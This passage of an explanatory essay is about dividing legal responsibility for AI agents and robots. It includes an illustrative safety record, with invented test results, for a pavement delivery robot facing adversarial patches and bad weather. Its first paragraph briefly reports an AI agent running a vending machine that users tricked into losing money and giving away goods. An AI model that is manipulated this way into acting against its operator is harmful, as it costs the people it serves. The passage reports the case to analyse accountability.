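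Responsibility is harder to divide when the system is an agent. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe an AI agent that ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the offices of its developer, Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A model supplier can't test for every group of users who might try to trick the agent, and the office hosting it can't retrain the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands, and argue that duties to disclose information don't solve it.

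The system developer is probably the best party to hold responsible by default, because only it can test all the parts together and choose the fallback. For the agent that issues refunds, the robot company is the system developer, even though it rents the language model. Contracts can divide the cost afterwards, but under the EU directive they can't limit what an injured person may claim.

### The robot's record

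The company can put its decisions into one short document. This is what it might look like, with invented results and an invented owner.

**Version 4, 1 October 2026.** The robot may operate on pavements in one city, by day and night, in dry weather or rain, at walking pace. The network may be wrong on at most 5.6% of frames.

| Threat | Decision and reason | Technique | Test result | Remaining risk, and who bears it |
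|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter dusk, night and rain | Assumed: certain every year | Training on labelled winter photographs; weekly labelled sample | Wrong on 3.4% of 1,500 winter frames | Missed people in unusual light: pedestrians |
| Printed patches and patterned clothes | Assumed: working designs are public | Distance sensor with a stop rule; patch training; patch finder | A tester with full access caused 1 failure to stop in 300 trials, when a wet black coat also defeated the sensor. True rate could be about 1.6% | Collision at walking pace: pedestrians |
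| A new rule about who counts as a pedestrian | Assumed: it has happened once | Relabel old photographs, then retrain | Wrong on 4.1% of 800 frames with scooter riders | Errors before retraining: scooter riders |
| Something nobody listed | Assumed: the list is incomplete | Generic detection; slow down, then stop | Flagged 1% of ordinary frames and 7 of 10 staged oddities | Unknown: mostly pedestrians |
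| Snow | Excluded: a few days a year, and no labelled photographs | Software refuses deliveries when snow is forecast | Refused 20 of 20 test deliveries | Sudden snow during a trip: pedestrians. Late parcels: customers |
| Bounded perturbations | Excluded from training: the attacker must open the robot or break into its software | Protected link between camera and network | Outside testers failed to alter the image in two weeks | An intruder with deeper access: pedestrians |

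**Events that reopen the decision:**

- any collision with a person
- one confirmed adversarial pattern in a frame from the street
- a stolen robot, or signs that someone has opened one
- an error rate above 5.6% in the weekly sample
- a published attack that defeats a camera and a distance sensor together
- a new network from the supplier
- a fleet of more than 500 robots, a new city or a new kind of cargo

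If none of these happens, the next review is on 1 April 2027.

Hanna Virtanen, head of product safety, answers for the choice. She approved both exclusions and can stop the whole fleet without asking anyone. Her deputy has the same power when she is away.

The company should keep the failure with the black coat in the record even after fixing it, so that the next engineer knows the two layers can fail together. It should also keep every old version, because people can normally bring claims under the EU directive for up to ten years after a product goes on sale. A court will then want to know what the company knew and when, and who decided to keep the robots running.
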